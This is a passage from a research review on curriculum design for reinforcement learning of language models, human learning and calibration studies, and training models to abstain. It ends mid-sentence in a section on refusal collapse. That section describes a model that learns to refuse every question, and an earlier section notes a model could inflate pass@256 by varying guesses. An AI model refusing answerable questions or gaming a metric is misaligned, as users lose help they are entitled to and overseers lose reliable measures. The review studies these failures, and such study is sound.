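Filtering also requires extra rollouts. With the 40–60% band, the model passed ordinary GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half as many updates, but filling each batch took so many more rollouts that training could take longer overall. Some of these rollouts are wasted because the filter discards suitable questions by chance. With 16 rollouts per question, the 40–60% band keeps a question with a true pass rate of 50% only 55% of the time, while the 30–70% band keeps it 92% of the time.

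### A bandit over difficulty levels

A program can avoid the wasted rollouts by predicting which questions will be useful before sampling them. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each machine is a category of problems, such as a difficulty level.

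A category's score is the average size of the advantages it produces. Advantages are the standardised distances from the group average that GRPO uses. After each update, the program moves its running estimate for the category towards the latest score. It then samples categories at random, favouring those with higher estimates but still occasionally trying the others.

When answers are scored right or wrong, a question with pass rate p gives the bandit an expected reward of 2√(p(1 − p)), so the bandit mostly favours questions of intermediate difficulty, as the band rule does. The program averages advantages rather than pass rates, so a category containing only trivial and hopeless questions correctly gets a low score.

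Chen and colleagues compared the bandit with random sampling and with a fixed easy-to-hard order, using two sizes of Qwen2.5. For the three puzzle types, the models trained on the easier levels, and the hardest level appeared only in the test. The table gives accuracy on these puzzles and on AIME 2024.

| Test | 3B: random | 3B: easy to hard | 3B: bandit | 7B: random | 7B: easy to hard | 7B: bandit |
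|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number) | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D (infer a rule) | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

The smaller model did best with the bandit on all four tests. For the larger model, random sampling worked best on two of the four, and on three of the nine in the full set. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already handle most of the problems and so needs a curriculum less. The smaller model's reported 33% improvement on AIME is relative, equivalent to an average of three correct answers instead of 2.25.

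The bandit may be more useful for mixed training. When Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model on all three puzzle types at once, accuracy on hard Countdown problems collapsed partway through under random sampling but stayed stable under the bandit. Most of this difference is missing from the final figures, 41.8% for random sampling and 42.8% for the bandit, because the paper reports each run's best checkpoint. The bandit's lead was larger on ARC-1D, at 32.7% to 25.1%.

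### Generating harder problems on demand

Filters and bandits choose from a fixed set of questions, which a model can eventually exhaust. RLVE generates new problems instead. Each of its 400 "environments" is a program that generates problems of one type at an adjustable difficulty and checks the answers. In the sorting environment, for example, harder problems have longer lists.

Training starts at the lowest difficulty level. After the model has made enough attempts at the current top level, the program checks its accuracy there and adds the next level if accuracy is at least 90%. The program draws problems from a sliding window of recent levels, with a separate window for each environment. The 90% threshold determines when to add harder problems rather than which problems to keep, so it is consistent with the case for intermediate difficulty.

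Zeng and colleagues tested the adaptive rule by training Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and on multiplication. With a narrow, easy range of levels, the model mastered everything and the share of questions producing an update fell to zero. With a very wide range, most problems were too hard to be useful. Adaptive difficulty kept the share of questions producing an update highest, and its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of the fixed ranges, including one that matched the test exactly.

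They then trained four models on 256 environments at once. Adaptive difficulty consistently beat a fixed range of levels 0 to 20 on types of problem that the models had not trained on. The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive rule, because no environment got beyond level 12 in the adaptive runs, so at least 38% of the fixed range's problems were at levels those runs never reached. A better fixed range would have narrowed the gap, but the adaptive rule avoids having to choose one by hand for each of the 256 environments.

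In the paper's best-known result, RLVE raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, starting from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had stopped improving on its original data. Continuing the original training added 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. This result is less informative about curricula, because RLVE brought in new problems as well as a new rule for choosing them. Variety clearly mattered, because increasing the number of environments from one to 4, 16 and 256 kept improving results on unfamiliar problems, even though a single environment can generate unlimited data.

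### Does staying at medium difficulty help?

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, found almost no benefit from keeping a model on questions of medium difficulty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with three random seeds per method.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All questions, no selection | 64.44% |
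| Pass rates of 37.5% to 62.5% throughout | 64.49% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 65.22% |
| Staged, up to pass rates of 25% to 50% | 65.91% |
| Staged, continuing to pass rates of 12.5% to 37.5% | 64.05% |

The staged method starts with questions the model usually solves and moves to a harder band when progress stalls. It beat every alternative in all three runs until it reached the hardest band, where accuracy fell each time. If anything, the comparison is unfair to the staged method, because Li and colleagues picked its checkpoint using separate questions but credited the first three methods with their best test score at any point in training.

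However, the gains are small. The 1.5-point advantage over no selection is about 19 of the 1,319 test questions, and the fixed easy-to-hard order achieved half of that gain without updating any estimates. The staged run also began with easier questions, so the experiment does not show that the harder band caused the improvement.

This is hard to reconcile with the gain of nearly 4 points that Bae and colleagues got from a similar band. Li and colleagues skipped questions outside the band, while Bae and colleagues kept sampling until the batch was full, so their updates drew on more useful data. The models and tests also differed. The benefit of medium difficulty seems to depend on the details of the training program.

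Li and colleagues also measured how quickly difficulty ratings go out of date. Of 270 tracked questions that began in the medium band, only 56 were still rated medium at the end of an ordinary training run. That supports re-estimating pass rates during training, although the fixed order did well with outdated rates.

### No single best order

Random order did about as well as ordered schedules in a broader comparison, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026). The study used artificial arithmetic and logic problems, with difficulty defined by the number of reasoning steps or the number of facts and characters. Six models trained on the easier levels and were tested on harder ones. The study compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using both reinforcement learning and imitation of worked solutions, with the same number of updates for every schedule.

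None of the schedules Mordig and colleagues tested, all fixed in advance, consistently beat random sampling. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, for instance, Llama 3.2-1B scored 3% before training, 27% after GRPO with random order, and 28% after GRPO with easy-to-hard order. This result undermines the general argument that models must master simple cases before harder ones, but it does not count directly against methods that adapt to the model.

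The best order can also depend on how difficulty is measured. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, ranked 20,000 maths problems by five families of measures, including the number of solution steps and the model's own uncertainty. They trained three models on worked solutions in ascending, descending and random order. When they ranked problems by number of steps, Llama 3.1-8B scored 70.9% on GSM8K with the longest solutions first, 62.5% with random order and 60.4% with the shortest first. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 21.9% with the shortest first and 20.3% with the longest first. For Mistral-7B on MATH, random order beat all eight orderings based on problem difficulty.

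Some of this is noise. Each test had 512 questions, so the difference between two scores near 60% has a standard error of up to 3 points, and the study made well over a hundred comparisons. In one of its more consistent findings, starting with the problems whose outcomes vary most, those with the highest p(1 − p), beat the reverse order in 12 of 15 cases. But five of those wins come from Mistral-7B, whose scores for the reverse order match its scores for an ordering by pass rate to the last digit. Two different orderings would rarely produce identical scores, so this may be a copying error.

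Learning from worked solutions also avoids the zero-update groups that online filtering is meant to address, so Jia and colleagues give little reason to doubt online filtering, even though they give good reason to doubt a universal order.

### How training at one difficulty affects the others

Ding and Ye (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked solutions to three kinds of task and found that a different fixed schedule worked best for each. The "Mix" schedule follows the easy-to-hard order but replaces half the examples at each stage with random ones.

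| Schedule | Sudoku | iGSM (arithmetic) | KodCode (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 20.5% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| Mix | 19.0% | 39.0% | 58.2% |
| Random | 16.4% | 35.3% | 60.7% |
| Adaptive, based on transfer | 23.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% |

Their explanation rests on gradients. Let g₁ be the gradient of the model's loss on easy problems, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and g₂ the gradient on hard ones. A small training step of size η on hard problems changes the loss on easy problems by about −η(g₁·g₂), where the dot product is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A step on easy problems would have changed it by −η(g₁·g₁). The ratio

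(g₁·g₂) / (g₁·g₁)

is the relative transfer from hard to easy. If a step on hard problems lowers the easy loss by 0.08, and a step on easy problems would have lowered it by 0.10, the relative transfer is 0.8. A negative value means that practising hard problems makes the model worse at easy ones.

An easy-to-hard schedule ends with only hard problems. In Sudoku, training on these transferred strongly to the easier levels, so the model kept its earlier skills. Transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks, where keeping some easier problems in the mix helped. The adaptive schedule in the last row re-estimates transfer every 25 steps and gives extra practice to the levels that benefit least from current training.

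The explanation is plausible, but it was tested on only three tasks. The arithmetic and programming tests had only 200 questions each, so the adaptive schedule's lead on KodCode is two or three questions. It won by more elsewhere, raising Llama 3.2-3B from 67.3% to 87.5% on the arithmetic task. The approximation also covers only one small step at a time.

An honesty curriculum would need a similar measurement, because training a model to abstain on questions it cannot answer may also make it wrongly abstain on questions it can answer.

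### New abilities or better odds?

Even a successful curriculum might only make a model quicker at finding answers that it could already produce. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, but a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Training that raises that 1% rate to 60% greatly improves pass@1 but can improve pass@256 only slightly. A large rise in pass@256 would suggest that the model can now solve problems it previously could not.

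*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that the training methods of the time produced no fundamentally new reasoning and left models limited by what their base models could do. If that is right, a reinforcement learning curriculum adds no abilities and only affects which existing ones become reliable.

The strongest reply involving a curriculum came in June 2026 from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their method runs three rounds of three steps:

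1. The model attempts each problem up to 256 times, and the program sorts problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve at all. The model learns to imitate them.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of difficulty chosen to include both solvable problems and ones near the limit.

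Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three maths benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

This shows that training can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts, but it does not settle whether choosing tasks well is enough. The teacher's solutions add outside information, which sceptics would expect a model to need. Cai and colleagues themselves argue that reinforcement learning has little to learn from when every attempt fails. Pass@256 also counts lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model could therefore raise its score by varying its guesses more, without reasoning any better.

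The dispute matters less for abstention than for mathematics, since any language model can already write "I don't know". Training has to teach the model when to give that reply. Making an existing behaviour more reliable could be enough, if the model has some usable information about which questions it will get wrong.

### The need for a cheap check

All these methods depend on a quick, automatic way to tell whether the learner succeeded. A simulator detects whether the robot reached its goal, and a program compares a maths answer with a key or runs code against tests. Many RLVE environments also use problems that are far easier to check than to solve. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, takes only a few simple rules.

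Curricula need automatic grading more than ordinary training does, because they use the grades both to reward the model and to choose its next tasks. One update in the experiments of Bae and colleagues used 256 graded answers, not counting those the filter discarded. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need more than four hours per update.

Abstention on factual questions can be checked automatically when an answer key exists, but a model's reports of its own shortcuts usually can't be. Zeng and colleagues leave adaptive training without automatic checks as an open problem, partly because it is unclear how to control difficulty without them.

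A less accurate grader would not solve the problem, because its mistakes distort the choice of tasks. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict at random 30% of the time. A task that the model always fails then appears to have a pass rate of 30%, and one that it always gets right appears to have a rate of 70%. Apart from sampling noise, every task falls inside the 30–70% band, so the filter keeps both the tasks the model has mastered and those it cannot do at all.

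## What does research on human learners show?

Psychologists have tested many of the rules teachers use to choose a learner's next task. There is only weak evidence that people learn best from moderately difficult work. Practice that is far too easy teaches less, but no single success rate stands out as best. There is better evidence that people can learn to judge what they do not know. Feedback can quickly bring their stated confidence closer to their actual results, though the improvement does not always extend to other kinds of question.

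### The zone of proximal development

Designers of automatic curricula often cite the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. His zone of proximal development is the distance between what a child can do alone and what they can do with help from an adult or a more capable classmate. The definition, reproduced in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, refers to abilities that are still "in the process of maturation".

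Vygotsky gave the example of two children who can each solve problems at the level of a typical eight-year-old. With hints and leading questions, one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other that of a nine-year-old. An ordinary test, taken without help, would give both children the same score.

The zone is therefore not the same thing as a 50% success rate. Consider three tasks with made-up success rates:

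| Task | Success alone | Success with a hint | In Vygotsky's zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | No, help makes no difference |
| B | 0% | 90% | Yes |
| C | 100% | 100% | No, the learner has mastered it |

A curriculum that keeps tasks with pass rates between 25% and 75% would choose A, which is like guessing a coin flip, and discard B. Vygotsky would have chosen B and discarded A.

Machine-learning researchers tend to use the term more loosely. *Transferable Curricula through Difficulty Conditioned Generators* (2023) notes that earlier work on generating training environments took the zone to mean problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the learner. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses it to limit how much harder each stage of training may be than the last. *Level Up* (2026) cites it as the inspiration for learner-dependent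 measures of difficulty, which it applies to maths and chess. These may be good rules, but Vygotsky's theory is not evidence for them, because it concerns the effect of help and sets no target success rate.

### Scaffolding and its removal

This help later became known as scaffolding, a term Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976). In their study, thirty children aged three to five built a pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks. A tutor let each child do as much as possible alone and stepped in when the child got stuck. Scaffolding can mean simplifying the task, pointing out what matters or demonstrating a step, and it is meant to be temporary.

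Learners' performance with help can be a poor predictor of their performance without it. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom practised maths with GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chat interface scored 48% higher in practice than a control group with no AI help, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Students who used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam.

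*The Unspoken Crisis of Learning* (2025) argues more generally that continuous AI support could shrink the zone, because learners stop struggling with anything. The Turkish result is consistent with this concern when the help supplies answers. Even the better-designed help in that study, which more than doubled practice scores, produced no clear gain in the exam.

A prompt that invites a model to say "I don't know" is a scaffold in this sense. A developer who wants to know what the model has learned should test it on prompts without the invitation.

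### Testing different success rates directly

The most direct test of middling difficulty comes from an online geography programme. In *Evaluation of the Impact of Question Difficulty on Engagement and Learning*, Papoušek, Stanislav and Pelánek (2016) randomly assigned about 37,000 learners to practise with a target error rate of 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%. The programme estimated what each learner knew and picked questions to match the target. Every tenth question was instead about a random place on the map, so that learning could be measured independently of practice difficulty.

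Learners with the 5% target clearly improved the most slowly. The other three groups differed little. The results therefore don't support a sharp optimum near the 85% rule's 15% error rate, though that rule strictly applies only to two-way choices.

Difficulty also affected who kept practising:

| Target error rate | Still practising after 10 questions | Returned after 10 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
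| 5% | 89.2% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 87.0% | 16.0% |
| 35% | 84.0% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 81.2% | 16.8% |

Learners given harder questions were more likely to quit at first, but slightly more likely to come back. These differences in who kept practising complicate the comparison of learning rates. On the map of European states, for example, the learners who stayed longest with very easy practice had started with less knowledge, which may explain part of that group's slow progress. The program also ran out of suitably hard questions. After about 40 questions on a map, the three groups given harder questions were making errors at similar rates on most maps, so the experiment could not have detected a large difference between them late in practice.

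An earlier trial in Math Garden, a Dutch arithmetic program, had the opposite result. It compared success rates of 60%, 75% and 90%, and Papoušek and colleagues report that children learned most in the easiest condition. But this was because they solved more problems. The Math Garden trial also taught arithmetic procedures, while the other trial taught facts.

Papoušek and Pelánek, in *Should We Give Learners Control Over Item Difficulty*, ran another randomised experiment with a geography program and found that letting learners control the difficulty had only a small overall effect, although it mattered more for some groups. In the 2016 trial, most learners called the difficulty appropriate when they were getting about 30% of questions wrong, but at least a third would have preferred easier or harder questions.

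### Mastery learning and the "two sigma" claim

In mastery learning, students move on only after reaching a set standard, usually a high one, on the current unit. Those who fall short get correction and another test. The standard determines when students get harder material, much like the 90% threshold that Zeng and colleagues use for their generated problems.

Much of its fame comes from the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who claimed in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma". A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, so researchers can use it to compare effects across different tests. An improvement of 0.2 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile, while an improvement of two moves the same student to the 98th.

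The claim rested on two small experiments by Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* reexamined their dissertations and found that the studies were well designed but tested more than tutoring. Over three weeks, children learned probability or map-making, chosen because the topics were new to them. Tutored children who scored below 80% on a unit quiz in one study, or 90% in the other, received correction and a second quiz. Children taught as a class got no second quiz.

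A third group had class teaching with the same cycle of quizzes and correction but no tutor, and it gained about 1.1 standard deviations. So roughly half of the two-sigma gain came from mastery learning. That half also includes the effect of extra teaching time, since correction and retesting added about an hour a week.

Later estimates of tutoring's effect are much smaller. Education Next cites a 2020 meta-analysis of 96 studies that put the average effect at 0.37 standard deviations. None of the studies found a two-sigma effect. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the type of test. In a 1982 meta-analysis, tutoring raised scores by 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests written by the researchers but by only 0.27 on broad standardised ones. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale* (2024) pooled 265 randomised trials and found that effects were only a third to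 a half as large in the studies that most resembled big public programmes.

### Software that adapts to the learner

Intelligent tutoring systems are the closest human equivalent of an automatic curriculum. They keep a running estimate of what each student knows and use it to choose problems and give hints. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) pooled 50 controlled evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper), which looked only at school mathematics, found far smaller gains. So did *The effectiveness of technology-supported personalised learning in low- and middle-income countries* (Major, Francis and Tsapali, 2021), which covered 16 randomised trials with 53,029 children.

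| Review | Evidence | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Kulik and Fletcher | Tests written for the study or course | 0.73 |
| Kulik and Fletcher | Standardised tests | 0.13 |
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper | School mathematics | About 0.05 |
| Major and colleagues | All personalised software | 0.18 |
| Major and colleagues | Software that adjusts to the learner's level | 0.35 |

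Much of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from how closely the test matches the lessons. Study size is another factor, since evaluations with up to 80 participants averaged 0.78 and those with more than 250 averaged 0.30. The studies with standardised tests also tended to be large school trials, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The last row is the best support here for matching tasks to ability, but it compares different programmes, which may have differed in other ways. Trials of tutoring systems don't isolate the choice of tasks either. Under the definition Kulik and Fletcher adopt, a tutoring system is "intelligent" only if it also helps students while they are working on a problem, so an effect of 0.66 could come entirely from this help.

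### Desirable difficulties

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork call a condition of practice a "desirable difficulty" if it slows the learner down at first but improves what they remember later. Examples include spreading practice over several days and answering questions from memory instead of rereading. Both can make practice harder without requiring harder questions.

There is good classroom evidence for spaced practice. Mawson and Kang pooled 31 results from more than 3,000 students and found that spaced practice outperformed massed practice by 0.54 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77).

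Interleaving, which means mixing several types of problem instead of finishing one type before starting the next, has produced less consistent results. In an experiment by Kornell and Bjork, people studied landscapes by twelve painters. They saw six painters' works one painter at a time and the other six painters' works mixed together. When asked who had painted new pictures, they did better with the painters whose works they had seen mixed.

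Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, pooled 59 studies of this kind. The average benefit was 0.42 standard deviations, but it varied widely with the material:

| Material | Effect of interleaving |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.34 |
| Expository texts | No significant effect |
| Words | −0.39 |

Brunmair and Richter favour an explanation based on attention: learners notice what separates categories when examples of different categories appear side by side, and what examples share when those of one category appear together. Interleaving should therefore help most when categories are easy to confuse, and the pooled data support this. Blocking works better for words grouped by a pronunciation rule or a shared concept, where the difficulty is spotting the common feature.

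The findings on human learners might be relevant to teaching a model when to abstain. A question about a famous person's birthday looks much like one about an obscure person's birthday, so "I know this" and "I don't know this" are easy to confuse. The findings suggest that a teacher should mix examples of the two.

### Help that stops helping

Novices and experts need different amounts of support, a pattern psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Worked solutions help beginners who do not know where to start, but they can slow down people who could already solve the problem.

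Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues tested this in a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies and 176 results. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that students with little prior knowledge learned 0.505 standard deviations more when teaching included a lot of support, while students with more knowledge did better with less support. The eLearning Coach adds that helping novices matters more than withholding help from experts. A teacher who is unsure of a student's level is therefore safer giving too much help than too little.

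The usual explanation is that a person's working memory can hold only a small amount of information at once. A novice has no spare capacity to search for a method, and an expert wastes capacity checking a redundant explanation against what they already know.

### People who know how much they know

American weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The US weather service began issuing rain forecasts as probabilities nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) examined several years of forecasts from Chicago and found that the stated probabilities closely matched how often it rained.

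Experience alone does not explain this. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, practising doctors estimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. When they put the chance at close to 90%, their highest estimates, only about a fifth of the patients had it. Forecasters answer the same question every day and learn the answer by the next, whereas a doctor may never find out what happened to a patient. Some of the doctors' high estimates may also have reflected caution more than belief, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

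Good calibration can also be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Useful confidence must also discriminate, meaning it is higher for claims that turn out to be true.

People can get better at forecasting through formal training as well as experience. From 2011 to 2015, US intelligence agencies sponsored tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political events, such as a leader leaving office by a certain date. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that randomly assigned some of them to a training module lasting less than an hour. The module taught habits such as starting from how often similar events had happened before. In each of the four years, trained forecasters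 had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones.

Because the Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, that gain alone does not show that people became better calibrated. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) measured calibration separately in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Over three years, forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points on average, and training reduced their overconfidence. They had volunteered to forecast in their spare time, so other people might respond less well to training.

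### Feedback on confidence

In laboratory studies, feedback has improved people's calibration quickly. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of eleven sessions and give the probability that each answer was correct. After every session, participants received a detailed summary comparing their probabilities with their results. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first summary. A second experiment with three sessions had the same outcome.

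The new skill transferred modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. One likely reason is that people mostly learned to adjust their stated confidence. For example, someone who says "90%" for every answer and learns that they are right 70% of the time can become perfectly calibrated by switching to "70%", but they still can't tell which answers are wrong.

Improving discrimination is harder, and a recent attempt is disputed. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) gave 61 people eight sessions of practice at judging images. One group got feedback on its confidence and the other only on its answers. The group that got feedback on confidence became more accurate in its confidence and better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. These gains extended to a memory task the group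 had not practised.

But Rouy and colleagues (2022) pointed out two flaws in *Metacognitive Improvement*. The first session carried no reward, unlike the later ones, and the instructions for the confidence scale did not match the scoring. They corrected both flaws in a preregistered experiment and found moderate evidence that the training had no effect on discrimination. It is fairly clear that feedback can correct how people use a confidence scale, but unclear whether it can make them better at spotting their own errors.

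### Exams that reward knowing your limits

Some exams penalise overconfidence. At University College London, Tony Gardner-Medwin developed a marking scheme in which medical students choose one of three certainty levels for each answer.

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark at 50% chance of being right | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
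| Medium | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| High | 3 | −6 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Under confidence-based marking, choosing medium confidence earns the most marks on average when the chance of being right is between 67% and 80%, and choosing high confidence earns the most above 80%. A student who always claims to be certain will end up with a negative total unless at least two thirds of the answers are right. Gardner-Medwin (2006) reported in *Confidence-Based Marking* that students who had practised with the scheme used the levels sensibly. There was no randomised comparison with students who had never used it, so this does not show how much of their skill came from the marking.

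Simple negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers and gives none for blanks, works less well. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people questions from American university-admission tests. When wrong answers carried no penalty, everyone answered every question, as Kalai and colleagues' account of test-taking models would predict. With a small penalty, people skipped some questions, and women skipped more than men with the same knowledge and confidence. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of this gap. People who skipped more also scored worse than their knowledge warranted, because the penalty was small enough that guessing would usually have raised their expected score.

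Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found that when Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam, the gender gap in skipped questions shrank by 70%. So a penalty makes people abstain, but how often they abstain reflects their temperament as well as their knowledge.

### Practice that feels better than it is

Easy practice can raise learners' confidence more than their lasting learning. In Kornell and Bjork's painting experiment, most participants thought they had learned at least as well when each artist's paintings were grouped together as when different artists' paintings were mixed, though most had learned more from mixing.

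In *Metacognition in Motor Learning*, Simon and Bjork (2001) had people practise three keystroke patterns, either one at a time or mixed together, and predict during practice how well they would do the next day. Those who practised one pattern at a time did better during training and predicted better results, but they did worse on the next day's test.

Reading has the same effect. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students study a short passage. One group read it in four periods, while another read it in one period and recalled it in the next three. The group that only read expected to remember more.

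| Method | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 83% | 40% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 71% | 61% |

The readers' confidence had some basis, since they did remember more at first, but they wrongly treated current performance as a guide to the future. In school mathematics, the gap between practice methods also changed over time. Growth Engineering, a training company, summarises a study of seventh-graders by Rohrer, Dedrick and Stershic in which students who did mixed practice scored 80% on a test one day later, compared with 64% for other students. After a month, the scores were 74% and 42%.

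Teachers who judge lessons by scores during practice will therefore tend to choose the wrong ones, and so will students who judge by how practice feels.

### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) asked people whether drawings were by European or Asian children. Participants were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. On tests where people got more than about 80% right, they were usually underconfident.

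Many psychologists took this as a flaw in human judgement. Critics replied that much of it comes from how researchers choose and sort the questions. Suppose a person says they are 70% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, which is perfect calibration. If a researcher then labels those 70 questions "easy" and the other 30 "hard", the person looks underconfident on the easy questions, where their accuracy is 100%, and overconfident on the hard ones, where it is 0%. Real studies sort less crudely, but sorting questions by results from the same test still produces a milder version of this illusion.

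The limits of the scale add to it. With two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so random error can only make a person's stated confidence too high when their accuracy is 50%, and too low when it is 100%.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) tested the first criticism in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. On general-knowledge questions that researchers had selected, people were 67% confident and 53% correct. On questions comparing randomly drawn German cities, they were 71% confident and 72% correct. Juslin, Winman and Olsson reviewed many such studies in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) and concluded that little of the effect remains after controlling for the limits of the scale and similar artefacts.

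However, random selection does not always eliminate overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, drew pairs of American states at random. People were still clearly overconfident when they judged which state had the higher voter turnout or graduation rate, subjects they knew little about. The hard–easy effect is probably partly real but smaller than the early studies suggested. Any study of confidence should choose its questions at random and measure their difficulty on separate data.

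### What carries over to models

Some of these findings depend on human traits that models don't share. Children in Math Garden learned more from easy problems because they did more of them, but the training program sets how many rollouts a model completes. Discouragement and fatigue are reasons to keep success rates high for students, but not for models. The effect of spacing depends on what people forget between sessions. A pause alone does not change a model's parameters, although training on other tasks in the meantime can erase a skill.

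The working-memory explanation of expertise reversal does not transfer easily to language models either, since they can take in a long worked solution at once. But another explanation would hold for any learner. Beginners get information from a demonstration that they cannot get from their own failed attempts, while experts learn more from seeing which of their attempts fail. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a few demonstrations make later reinforcement learning far more effective.

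In Vygotsky's zone, a child who fails alone can still learn from a hint, because the hint adds information. A model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards gets no hints, so it can't learn from task B in the earlier table. If the developer adds hints or demonstrations, task B becomes one of the most useful tasks available, but a curriculum that measures only unaided pass rates would never select it.

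The case for mixing categories carries over in part to model training. Any learner needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to find the boundary between them. People also notice contrasts between neighbouring items, but a training program averages over many questions before each update, so their order within a batch makes no difference.

The calibration findings transfer best to models, because any learner needs feedback over many questions to become calibrated. The weather forecasters had that feedback, which the doctors largely lacked. Developers can easily give it to models on questions with an answer key, by basing the reward on a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

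Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants saw a summary of 200 answers and could reason about it, which may be why one session was nearly enough. A model trained with rewards, by contrast, gets one number per answer and has to improve through many small updates. People also start with a lifetime's experience of being wrong and a clear idea of what a probability means, so how fast they learn doesn't predict how fast models will.

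Developers should take the finding of limited transfer most seriously. People who became calibrated on one kind of question were not always calibrated on another, even though they understood what they had learned. A model that learns to abstain on trivia may likewise keep guessing about medicine or its own code. In the education trials, effects were several times larger on narrow tests close to the lessons than on broad ones, which suggests testing a model on unfamiliar material and without the support it had in training.

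## Why does rewarding "I don't know" so often make a model refuse everything?

Penalising wrong answers can teach a model to refuse every question instead of only those it is likely to get wrong, a failure called refusal collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete explanation. The collapse can begin when a model would lose points overall by answering every question in its training mix. Losses on the hard questions then make it less likely to answer the easy ones too, and the separate penalty meant to keep it close to its original behaviour loses its effect as this happens.

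### Abstention as a gate

Che and colleagues describe the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. Each question has a gate score v, and the model answers with probability

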